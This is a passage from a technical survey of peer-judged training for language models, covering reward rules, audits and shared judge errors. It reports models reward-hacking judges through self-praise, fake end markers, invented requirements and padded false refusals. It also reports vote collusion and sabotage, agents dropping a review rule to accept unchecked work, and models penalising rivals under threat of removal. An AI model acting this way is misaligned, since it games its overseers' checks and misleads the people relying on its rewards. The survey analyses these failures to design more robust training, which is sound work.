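Chen and colleagues prove that honest voting is an equilibrium under this rule, and that it earns judges at least as much reward as any other equilibrium in which they all behave alike. The proofs assume that the entries look equally good before anyone reads them and that preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if x usually beats y and y usually beats z, then x beats z even more often. The rule still favoured honest voting on real data about people's sushi and music preferences, which fit these conditions only roughly.

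The proof also assumes that a judge's report depends only on its own preference, not on which entries it is comparing. This is a serious restriction for language models. Suppose all judges rank by agent number, so A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. The vote for A over C earns 2 and the other two votes earn 0, an average of 0.67, which is about twice what honest judges earned. The rule rewards any order the judges share, so ranking by length would earn just as much. Labels therefore still need to be shuffled, and the rule does not protect against a shared preference for long answers.

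The rewards for judging are also noisy. In the four-agent example, the rule gives each agent a total of 2 for its three votes, including D, whose ballot is circular. The program would need many tasks to tell good judges from poor ones.

### Comparing reports over several tasks

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use a different rule, which looks at several tasks at once. Judges label answers as right or wrong, and the program splits the answers into two sets. For two judges and one set, it calculates

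(both say right × both say wrong) − (only the first says right × only the second says right)

where each term is a number of answers. The payment is the result for one set multiplied by the result for the other.

Suppose each set has four answers, and both judges label the same two right and the same two wrong. Each set gives 2 × 2 − 0 = 4, so the reward is 4 × 4 = 16. If both judges label every answer right, each set gives 4 × 0 − 0 = 0 and the reward is 0, although they agree completely. A judge that reverses all its labels still gets 16, because each set then gives −4 and −4 × −4 = 16. The rule therefore relies on judges using "right" and "wrong" with their intended meanings from the start.

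The guarantee of honesty holds only if the tasks are alike, each judge uses the same strategy on all of them, and the judges' mistakes are independent given the true answer. Chen and colleagues argue that running the models separately ensures independence. Separate runs prevent copying, but models trained on similar data can still make the same mistakes.

Their experiment adjusted the probabilities that three models with about 7 billion parameters gave to answers, without changing the models' weights. The models' majority answer was then correct on 70.7% of questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 60.0% for the best other method and 62.7% for the best of the three models before the adjustment. On GPQA the majority scored 22.5%, the best of the methods tested but below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. None of the comparison methods rewarded the same three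 models for simple agreement, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reward rule contributed.

### Training models with peer prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, went further and used peer prediction to train a model. Their method rewards answers instead of votes. A separate language model, called the expert, estimates how probable another participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading the answer under evaluation. The score is

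log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

If reading an answer raises the expert's probability for another answer from 0.2 to 0.4, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the score is −0.69. The program averages these scores over the other participants. The idea is that an honest, informative answer tells the expert something about the problem, which helps it predict what others will write. (As printed, the algorithm also has each answer predict itself, which would be better left out.)

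The expert doesn't need to know which answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the models it evaluates. For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then collected answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was told to deceive. An expert with only 135 million parameters scored the answers, and the researchers used DPO to train the fine-tuned model on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters.

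Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separate honest answers from deceptive ones. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction tended to improve as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers argue that a strong expert can largely work out an answer alone, whereas a weak one relies on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms the weak expert's predictions more and gets a lower score.

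These results held only under certain conditions:

- **Enough honest participants.** With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. A 360-million-parameter expert coped better, but its results were mixed with three deceptive participants.
- **A suitable expert.** The correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, −0.04 with 3 billion and −0.16 with 7 billion. An ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24.
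- **A suitable subject.** Average scores for different areas of mathematics had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. The figure was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

The last condition is a particular problem for peer-judged training, because mathematics, where peer prediction worked well, is also where checking answers is easiest.

The theory has similar limits. Answering honestly is an equilibrium with the highest possible payoff if all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about which answers are likely. If their beliefs differ, a weaker guarantee holds for large and varied groups. Neither result rules out participants coordinating on deceptive answers.

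This method could score ballots instead of answers, rewarding a judge when its votes helped an expert predict the other ballots. Qiu and colleagues didn't test this. Judges that shared a preference for longer answers would also make one another's ballots easier to predict, so the program would still need an independent check on what the judges had in common.

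## When agents gain by voting dishonestly

An agent earns rewards for its ballot, as described in the last section, and for its entry. If its votes can affect the reward for its entry, it may have a reason to vote against its own judgement. A dishonest vote here means a vote for the entry the judge thinks is worse, or a tie when the judge has a clear preference.

An agent's votes can't change its own win rate when the program leaves out self-comparisons. The same is true of wins minus losses and the Copeland score, which also use only the pairs that contain the agent's own entry. But an agent can gain from dishonest votes once the program processes the scores further.

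### How an agent's votes can raise its own reward

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is one such step. A's votes can't change A's distance from the group mean, but they move the scores of B, C and D, which changes the standard deviation. In the four-agent example, A voted B>C, B>D and C>D. Suppose it votes C>B, D>B and C>D instead.

| Entry | Win rate, original ballot | Advantage, original ballot | Win rate, new ballot | Advantage, new ballot |
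|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | +1.26 | 0.83 | +1.63 |
| B | 0.67 | +0.63 | 0.33 | −0.82 |
| C | 0.33 | −0.63 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | 0.17 | −1.26 | 0.33 | −0.82 |

The scores of A's rivals are now closer together, so the standard deviation falls from 0.26 to 0.20 and A's advantage rises by 29%. B's entry, which had come second, now has a negative advantage.

A, a strong author, would get a higher advantage by judging carelessly than by judging carefully. There are eight ways to vote on three pairs without ties. Compared with A's original ballot, six of the other seven give A a higher advantage and one gives the same advantage. If A voted by coin toss, its advantage would average 1.49, and if it called all three pairs equal, it would get the full 1.63.

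An agent below the mean has the opposite incentive, because a larger standard deviation brings its negative advantage closer to zero. D does best by voting A>B, A>C and B>C, which raises its advantage from −1.26 to −0.94. This ballot matches the group's overall ranking, so D gains by casting it whatever it thinks of the entries. A single ballot matters less in larger groups, because it supplies a third of each rival's comparisons in a group of four and a seventh in a group of eight.

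Rewards by rank create a different incentive, because an agent can gain by lowering a close rival's win rate. Suppose that first place earns 1, second place 2/3, third place 1/3 and last place 0, as in the seeded knockout described earlier. Without ties, the standard deviation of these rewards is the same on every task, so dividing by it does no harm. But as shown earlier, B can take first place by voting against A in both of the pairs where it can. B's reward then rises from 2/3 to 1, although its own win rate hasn't changed.

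Bradley–Terry scores aren't impartial even before the program divides them by their standard deviation. The fit estimates all the strengths together, so an agent's score depends partly on comparisons between its rivals. If D changes one vote from A>C to C>A, it still has one win in six, but its score rises from −1.38 to −1.23 because its rivals are now closer in strength and C is harder to beat. If the program then does the division, the same change lowers D's advantage from −1.28 to −1.65.

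The effect can be larger when the schedule is uneven. In the earlier example with P, Q, R and S, S's only opponent was R, which it beat 3–1. Q also beat R 3–1. Suppose the author of S cast one of the votes for Q over R. If it votes for R instead, Q and R draw 2–2, and S's score rises from 0 to 0.55, level with P's. Under Bradley–Terry scoring, an agent can therefore gain by voting for opponents it has already beaten.

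### Scoring rules that close the loophole

For win rates and Copeland scores, the simplest remedy is fixed scaling, where the program subtracts the known mean and divides by a constant that no vote affects. With win rates and a constant of 0.26, A's advantage is 1.28 however it votes. The compromise mentioned earlier, adding 0.1 to the standard deviation, only weakens the incentive to vote dishonestly, since A would still raise its advantage from 0.92 to 1.10 by switching its vote.

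A program can also keep a separate scale for each task by leaving each agent's own ballot out of the standard deviation used for that agent. No agent can then change its own advantage by how it votes, provided that the program still subtracts a fixed mean. However, the advantages no longer add up to exactly zero.

Neither method helps with ranks or Bradley–Terry scores, where an agent's votes on its rivals affect its reward before any scaling. For these rules, the program can divide the agents into two groups that judge only each other's entries, then score and normalize each group separately. An agent's votes then have no effect on any score in its own group, so the rewards are impartial under all the rules discussed here. If the program pooled both groups to calculate the standard deviation, an agent's votes could again affect its own reward.

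Splitting eight agents into two groups of four reduces the number of votes from 168 to 48, and each entry still has 12 comparisons. But the program compares each entry with only three rivals instead of seven, so a good entry in a strong group may get a negative advantage while a weaker one in the other group gets a positive advantage.

### How training could find dishonest votes

As with self-votes, training can produce dishonest votes without any agent planning them if the program trains the ballot's text on the advantage of the agent's entry. By chance, A will sometimes cast a careful ballot and sometimes a careless one. When A's entry does well, the update reinforces either kind, but it reinforces a careless ballot, which came with an advantage of 1.63, more than a careful one, which came with 1.26. Because one kind can only become more likely if the other becomes less likely, careless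 ballots replace careful ones over many tasks.

This pressure is more consistent when the agents have separate weights. A strong model with its own weights is usually above the mean, so the updates keep pushing it to level its rivals' scores. A weak model is pushed towards the group's ranking instead. The division therefore most distorts the votes of the best authors, who may also be the best judges.

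Under a shared policy, the same weights write strong entries on some tasks and weak ones on others. A gains 0.37 by levelling its rivals, but D would lose the same amount by doing so. If the copies can't tell how good their own entries are, the pressures for and against levelling roughly cancel. They don't cancel if a copy can estimate its own standing, for example because its entry is still in its context when it votes. Nor do they cancel under rewards by rank, where voting down a close rival never lowers a copy's reward. The copies gain nothing as a group, since the rewards across ranks always add up to the same total, but the update credits each ballot to the copy that cast it, so the habit can still spread.

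The program can remove the direct pressure to vote dishonestly by not applying the entry's reward to the ballot text. If the entry and the ballot are in the same transcript, it has to mask the ballot or give it a separate reward, as CoNL does.

Even then, training on the entries can change how agents vote. Training a model to review can also make it worse at solving tasks. In *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), one model both solves tasks and reviews a peer's solutions. When the researchers trained only the calls involved in reviewing, the model solved 80.8% of its tasks, down from 85.8% before training. When they also rewarded it for solving its tasks, it solved 86.7%.

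### Competitive behaviour without training

Some models may vote strategically before any training, just because they read in the prompt that they are competing. Most of the research on this uses fixed models, so it measures how prompts affect voting and not how training on rewards would change it.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether models vote strategically. A model receives its own preferences, the other voters' ballots and the voting rule, and casts a ballot. A program tries every possible ballot to check whether a false one would have produced a winner that the model prefers. The benchmark has 600 elections with five voters and three to five candidates, and the model can benefit from a false ballot in exactly half of them.

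The paper reports results only for simple baselines, not for any language model. One baseline, casting a random ballot, is relevant to training because training explores partly at random. In elections where a false ballot can get the voter a better winner, a random ballot does so 22% of the time. The figure is also 22% for Copeland scoring and 13% for the Borda count, which resembles counting wins. Training might therefore come across helpful false ballots fairly often. But random ballots can also give the voter a worse winner, and their average gain in these elections is only 0.05 places in the voter's preference order, against 1.26 for the best possible ballot.

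An agent can't change its own Copeland score, but Copeland scoring can still be open to manipulation in this benchmark because its voters have no entry of their own and care only about who wins.

In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the models do have something at stake. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 wrote competing proposals over several rounds. The researchers told them in the prompt that the discussion was a zero-sum game and that the loser would be removed from the platform. Another language model rated the proposals for flattery, inflammatory tone, exaggerated claims and attacks on rivals, and the researchers averaged the four ratings.

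| Task | Ordinary debate | Competitive debate | Competitive debate with a fair outside judge | Competitive debate with peer voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Research proposals | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Factual questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 | – |

In the peer-voting version, each agent named the worst of its peers' proposals, and the majority vote eliminated one agent. The figures for this version are averages of the four published ratings. Peer voting reduced competitive behaviour about as much as an outside judge did. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the votes depended mainly on quality, and note that the results roughly matched the models' order on a public leaderboard.

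The text that accompanied the votes became more competitive, though. The rating for scapegoating, which means criticizing an opponent to protect oneself, rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third on essays, and from 0.04 to 0.48 on research proposals. The elimination rule gives agents a reason to vote this way, because removing a rival keeps the voter in the game. But the format probably explains part of the rise. About one agent left per round, so usually only two remained by the third, and each had only one peer to name. The ratings also describe how agents justified their votes, so they don't measure how many votes went against the voter's real assessment.

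Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested whether models would pay to hold a peer back. Eight models chose how to allocate points between themselves and a peer. In one version, the options were:

- 5 points for the model and 7 for the peer
- 4 for the model and 1 for the peer
- 2 for the model and −2 for the peer
- −1 for the model and −6 for the peer.

After the model's first choice, the researchers told it whether it was ahead or behind and let it revise that choice. They then showed it a move by the peer and let it revise again. Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that penalized the peer heavily, even when this lowered its own score, while Mistral Small kept cooperating. In one conversation, a Qwen model gave up four points to lower the peer's score.

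This evidence is suggestive at best. The prompt presented the game as a competitive evaluation, the researchers invented the peer's moves, and the paper relies largely on selected transcripts and heat maps. A model that chooses 4 points for itself and 1 for its peer over 5 for itself and 7 for its peer may simply assume that the higher score wins. Still, a model had to give up points in this game to lower its rival's score, whereas under raw win rates a voter loses nothing by voting against a rival, so even a weak preference for staying ahead could decide a close vote.

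### Sabotage and vote trading

Scientific peer review has a similar conflict of interest, because reviewers often compete with the authors they review. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated peer review with 500 agents in five research areas, using public statistics from two large machine-learning conferences. Each paper had four reviewers, and the conference accepted the top 27% of papers in each area. Reviewers could sabotage by lowering a competitor's score two levels, or collude by giving an ally the top score. Each false review had a 1% chance of an audit, which barred the reviewer from submitting for two rounds.

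For every 1% of reviews that were false, collusion changed 4.4% of the list of accepted papers, compared with 0.7% for sabotage. But sabotage lowered the correlation between scores and quality by 0.20, while collusion left it almost unchanged. The lower correlation may matter more for training, because every score affects the update, not just those near a cutoff.

The agents sabotaged more when their scores affected how many papers they could submit later. They followed a formula for maximizing their accepted papers and weren't language models. When every agent could submit three papers per round, they sabotaged 10% of the time, and the total quality of the accepted papers fell by 1.5%. When an agent's limit depended on its past scores, they sabotaged 61% of the time, and total quality fell by 13.5%. Reputation schemes also give each result lasting consequences, so they could encourage sabotage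 in the same way.

Li and colleagues also ran a smaller version with 50 language-model agents, ten of them in two alliances of five. The table shows how often reviewers lowered a rival's score when they could.

| Model | Reviewers outside alliances | Members told to maximize the alliance's acceptances | Members told to maximize only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12% | 75% | 39% |
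| Qwen3.7-Flash | 13% | 30% | 26% |

Part of the difference is rational. When sabotage removes an accepted paper, a rejected one takes its place, and that paper is five times as likely to come from an alliance of five as from a single author. But even when members had only their own papers to think about, they still sabotaged more, and agents following the formula showed no such effect. Apparently, just telling the models about an alliance made them more hostile to outsiders. The prompts listed sabotage as an option, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models would think of it themselves.

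The harm to quality seen in the larger simulation also didn't appear in the DeepSeek version with a fixed submission limit. There, allowing sabotage raised the total quality of accepted papers by about 8%, possibly because authors submitted more. They chose to submit nothing in 7% of their decisions, down from 13% without sabotage.

With pairwise votes, sabotage and collusion are often the same act, because a vote for an ally over an outsider helps one and harms the other. An impartial rule doesn't prevent this, because allies gain from each other's votes and not from their own. Suppose that C and D, the two lowest-scoring agents in the example, agree to favour each other:

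- C changes its ballot from A>B, A>D, B>D to A>B, D>A, D>B.
- D changes its ballot from B>A, A>C, C>B to B>A, C>A, C>B.

Every entry then has three wins, so all four advantages are zero. Changing three of the twelve votes has erased the ranking. C and D no longer receive negative advantages of −0.63 and −1.26, and A and B lose their positive ones.

Training is less likely to produce this trade than the standard-deviation loophole. When C votes for D, C's own reward doesn't change unless D votes for C in return, so with raw win rates and no memory between tasks, the update doesn't push C towards the trade. Something has to connect the two votes: agents might remember earlier ballots, or copies of one policy might learn to reward a recognizable phrase. Clearing the agents' memory and changing the groups between tasks removes the connection through memory, but not the one through a shared phrase.

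Drawing judges from a large pool also limits trading. Li and colleagues prove that if a program picks R reviewers at random from a pool of A agents, an author with m allies meets at least one of them with a probability of at most

R × m / (A − 1)

With four reviewers and 19 allies, the probability that at least one reviewer is an ally is about 58% in a pool of 100 agents and 0.8% in a pool of 10,000. It is 100% in a small voting group where every eligible agent judges every pair. Even a very large pool gives no protection if all the agents run on the same weights and have learned the same signal.

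### When every judge approves

Judges can also be lenient to everyone instead of trading votes with particular allies. Pairwise voting largely prevents agents from gaining this way, because one entry's win is another's loss and calling every pair a tie leaves every advantage at zero. But when verdicts are "accept" or "reject", leniency can raise everyone's reward. In the version of CoMAS without a scorer, training led the evaluators to approve every solution.

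Luo and colleagues analyse why agents approve work they haven't checked. In their experiment, two agents each solve a task and then review the other's work, ten times in a row. The rules allow an agent to accept the work only if it has received the other's complete work log. In the main version, the logs are far longer than the messages the agents can send, so the rules require them to reject every time. Both agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work is actually correct.

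If the peer's work is correct with probability p, accepting it unseen earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). The agents solved about 87% of their tasks, so accepting unseen work earned about 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it, as the rule required, earned about 1.3.

Penalizing the acceptance of wrong work is an obvious correction, but the penalty has to be large. Suppose that a right verdict earns 1, a wrong rejection −1, and a wrong acceptance −(1 + λ). Blind acceptance still earns more as long as

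λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The limit is about 11 when p is 0.87 and 36 when p is 0.95. As agents get better at their tasks, the penalty has to grow, and rare but very large penalties make training noisy.

The model, Qwen3.6-27B, never accepted without the log in the first episode, but over all ten episodes both agents did so 65% of the time. After every episode, each agent wrote private notes on the feedback, and these notes gradually led it to drop the rule. The agents' weights didn't change during the experiment, so the behaviour came from their memory and the scoring rather than from training.

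Luo and colleagues then used training to remove it. Their reward depends on whether the log arrived:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No log | −1 | 0 |

After 192 training interactions of six episodes each, both agents accepted without the log in only 1% of episodes, and the share of tasks solved was almost unchanged at 86.5%. In a version where the log could get through, the model accepted 92% of the time after receiving the log, as it had before training, so it hadn't learned to reject everything. When paired with an untrained partner, the trained model accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while the partner did so in 69%. The test covered ten sequences of tasks in one environment, so it isn't clear how far this behaviour would carry over to other rules.

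*PROVE* also normalizes rewards differently from the schemes above. It runs each sequence of tasks four times and compares an agent's verdict with its verdicts at the same point in the other runs. Applied to peer voting, this would close the standard-deviation loophole for win rates, because a vote in one run can't change the scores in another. It would also multiply the compute needed to generate and judge entries.

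*PROVE* is the only one of the five studies in this section that trains its agents. It trains them against dishonest approval, but not on rewards from pairwise votes. The calculations with A, B, C and D show which votes training on those rewards would favour, but the five studies can't show how quickly agents would learn to cast them.

The *PROVE* reward works because a program can check whether a log arrived. A vote on two essays has no equivalent check. A program could check that a passage the judge quotes appears in the essay, but not that the judge's criticism of the passage is fair.

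The program can audit judges with pairs where it knows the better entry, such as one right and one wrong answer to a mathematics problem. If it shows the two in random order, a judge that votes without reading is right only half the time, so an agent can't gain by voting blindly the way it could by accepting blindly. The audits also have to be frequent. A's dishonest ballot gained it 0.37. If the program audits one ballot in a hundred and always detects dishonesty, the penalty has to exceed 37 to outweigh that gain, compared with 3.7 if it audits one in ten. And if the program audits only mathematics pairs, an agent can learn to vote honestly on mathematics and strategically on essays.

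## What authors learn when peers are the audience

Authors learn to write whatever wins comparisons, so if the judges consistently favour something other than quality, the authors learn to produce that instead. This can happen even when the judges are audited and honest.

### Ways to win without being better

The simplest way for an author to win over a judge is to write more. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists a preference for long, fluent and confident answers among the known faults of language-model judges. SERL needed its length rule for this reason. Using words the judge favours can work just as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that gave high marks for certain keywords. A program that automatically rewrote a model's instructions detected this and had the model wrap every explanation in a stock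 preamble full of those words, which raised the scores without adding content.

Confident mistakes can also win votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had models mark other models' answers and found that each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. The judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. Peers that share a misconception will accept one another's wrong answers in the same way, and an author that correctly contradicts them will lose votes.

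An entry can contain text aimed at the judge, such as a false instruction or praise for the entry itself. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes training models to predict how software environments respond, reports self-praise as a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task.

Finally, entries tend to become alike. Suppose authors can write in style X or style Y, and X wins 60% of the comparisons between the two. An X entry then wins half its comparisons with other X entries and 60% of those with Y entries. A Y entry wins 40% of its comparisons with X entries and half of those with other Y entries. X's average win rate is therefore 10 percentage points higher for any mix of styles, so training keeps increasing X's share until Y disappears, even though judges preferred Y in 40% of the comparisons between the two. If the agents share a policy, they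 all move towards X together. Once their entries are nearly identical, chance decides most of the votes.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that scores for single outputs don't reveal this loss of variety, because every remaining output may be good. Pairwise votes don't reveal it either. To detect it, the program has to measure variety separately, for example by counting the different approaches the agents take to the same task.

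### When more judges help

Suppose three judges each pick the better entry 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 34.3% of pairs and exactly two are right on 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than one judge. Secret voting doesn't help with shared mistakes like these, because the judges haven't copied one another.

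Shared mistakes harm training more than the gap of 8.4 points suggests. Independent mistakes largely average out, because they favour a padded entry on one task and a short one on the next. A shared mistake pushes authors in the same direction every time, and they can learn to cause it. Suppose that the judges are wrong whenever the worse entry is padded and right otherwise. If padding spreads, so that the worse entry is padded in 60% of pairs instead of 30%, the judges' accuracy falls from 70% to 40%, although the judges haven't changed.

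One measure of shared error is the effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, the effective number is n, and if they are identical, it is 1. No matter how many judges the program adds, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ.

### Shared errors in panels of models

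*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied this formula to ten judges, made by giving each of five open models two prompts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so their votes carried about as much information as those of 3.5 independent judges. This number doesn't predict how often the majority is right. The table compares other panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

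| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 leading commercial models and the 5 open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strong judges in the second row come from different companies, yet they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding the five open models to the six commercial ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three strong judges still did better without the others. On a set of safety comparisons where the strong models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for those three.

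Hossain and colleagues also trained two copies of a Qwen judge that differed only in the random seed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Copies that share a policy are likely to be at least this similar.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an even lower effective number. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate logically, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent judges. Giving more weight to accurate judges closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, even when Kohli used the correct labels to set the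 weights. The choice of items may explain part of the gap, since people disagreed strongly on a third of them. But the effective number was also about 2 on a test that used pairwise preferences.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another type of automated judge, so using a different kind of system does not guarantee independent errors.

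Discussion among judges can make matters worse. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, had one model compare two answers and then debate its verdict with a critic. They measured how often the verdict stayed the same after a change that shouldn't affect it. The figures below are for a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen as both judge and critic.

| Change | Verdict unchanged, no debate | Verdict unchanged after one round | Verdict unchanged after three rounds |
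|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the two answers | 77.2% | 69.6% | 70.2% |
| Lengthening one answer | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Adding a claim that most people prefer one answer | 72.8% | 68.7% | 68.5% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. Some of the drop could instead come from added randomness, because the measure counts any changed verdict and the prompt encouraged the critic to disagree. In another design, a further model read several independent judgements and wrote its own, and its verdicts were less biased than a single judge's.

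### Authors trained against a model judge

The panels above show judges' mistakes but not how authors respond to them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained authors against model judges and used a stronger reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, to detect exploitation. The reference judge first scored a large set of answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Each small judge then supplied the GRPO reward for three author models, and the reference judge scored the authors' answers to 1,000 new prompts. An author was exploiting the small judge's mistakes if its score from that judge rose while its score from the reference judge fell.

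Some small judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first, which they had learned to do by imitating the reference. The two kinds agreed with the reference about equally well before they were put to use, but they had very different effects on the authors.

When the judges gave a score immediately, most authors eventually earned the maximum of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the reference judge collapsed. A larger training judge delayed this but didn't prevent it. Neither a penalty for moving away from the original model nor marking criteria written by the reference judge solved the problem.

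When judges reasoned before deciding, the authors' scores rose with both the training judge and the reference judge, and climbed fastest after 700 to 1,000 training steps. These scores were misleading. All 100 answers that Liu and colleagues inspected refused the request and then added text to make the refusal look correct. For example, one prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to succeed. The author, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added a marker to suggest that the answer had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned this exact request. The reference judge kept approving such answers even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them.

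The strategy also fooled a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the Llama author scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on difficult prompts, and the other two authors did not do as well.

A smaller experiment came closer to peer voting. The judge compared every pair of answers in a group, and each answer's reward was its win rate. After training, the judge that reasoned before deciding agreed with the reference on 94.8% of pairs, but the Llama author still learned to exploit it. The author's answers contained false end-of-file markers, repeated self-praise and invented requirements that the answers met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own. The author scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. Using comparisons instead of scores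 did not prevent the exploitation. Comparisons may even make invented requirements more effective, because the rival's answer fails to meet them.

### How much of the improvement was real

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured what share of an author's gain the judge had merely imagined. Their judges were small reward models. The reference was the average score of two larger reward models, and two Gemma 4 judges checked it independently. "Rent" is the economists' term for income that doesn't come from producing anything of value. Here it means reward that the reference score doesn't support:

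share of gain that is rent = 1 − (gain in reference score / gain in training score)

After 600 steps, the share was between 41% and 66% for the four combinations of a Qwen or Llama author with a Qwen or Llama reward model. The reference score levelled off and barely fell. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Since a similar penalty failed in the other study, this one may not be enough when training goes further or the judge is easier to fool.

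They then asked the authors about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, and also asked them ordinary factual questions.

| Author | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left ordinary questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before this training | 83% | 10% |
| Llama before this training | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen, trained with the Qwen reward model | 97% | 10% |
| Llama, trained with the Qwen reward model | 100% | 10% |
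| Qwen, trained with the Llama reward model | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, trained with the Llama reward model | 30% | 98% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen reward model gave high scores to confident details, so the authors trained on its scores learned to invent them. The Llama reward model came to give higher scores to answers that explained how to look something up, so its authors learned to do that instead of answering. They invented less, but this was hardly a gain in honesty, since the Llama author's share of correct answers to ordinary questions fell from 35% to 2%.

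Length was associated with 14% to 30% of the rent. Formatting, such as headings and lists, accounted for 35% when both the author and the reward model were Qwen, but no more than 4% with the Llama reward model. A designer who removes one known bias, such as a bias toward lists, may therefore miss most of the problem with a different judge.

Reward models scored authors from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher, similar to the bias towards relatives described earlier. But a related reward model was no easier for authors to exploit than an unrelated one. This is mildly reassuring for groups of related models, but less informative about a shared policy, where the author and the judge are the same model and change together.

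### Checking some answers during training

Wang and colleagues also tested audits. On a random fraction of answers, the program replaced the training score with the reference score and subtracted a fine if the answer had too much rent. They made the fine larger when audits were rarer, so that the audit rate times the fine stayed constant. The last column shows how often the Gemma judges preferred the trained Qwen author's answers to those it gave before training.

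| Method | Answers audited | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 66.6% |
| Rare audits, large fine | 2% | 67.2% |
| Audits without a fine | 5% | 68.0% |
| Frequent audits, small fine | 20% | 71.4% |
| Audits of suspicious answers, with a fine | 5% planned, 8.2% actual | 73.1% |
| Penalty for length, no audits | 0% | 60.4% |
| Lower of two reward models' scores, no audits | 0% | 61.4% |

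Rare, large penalties hardly helped, partly because they gave a few answers extreme negative advantages that dominated the update. For the same reason, auditing 1% of ballots with a very large penalty, discussed in the last section, may work less well than the expected penalty suggests.

An answer counted as suspicious if the training reward model scored it much higher than a reward model from the other family did. There was slight evidence that the author learned to stay just below the audit threshold, although it could have been chance. In a peer group, it would take little extra work to choose entries for checking by how much the judges disagree, but this would miss errors that all the judges share.

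The judges in both studies were outsiders that stayed fixed while the authors trained, so the sizes of these effects don't carry over to peer voting. Peer voting still rewards authors for whatever wins, so the incentive is the same. It may also be more vulnerable to manipulation if each judge reads all the entries at once and returns a single ballot, because text aimed at the judge in one entry can then affect its verdicts on all of them.

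### Training on the most common answer

Peer judges can change during training, and research on self-training shows how a reward that changes with the model can fail. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 32 answers to each mathematics problem. Each answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the most common result, right or wrong, and 0 otherwise.

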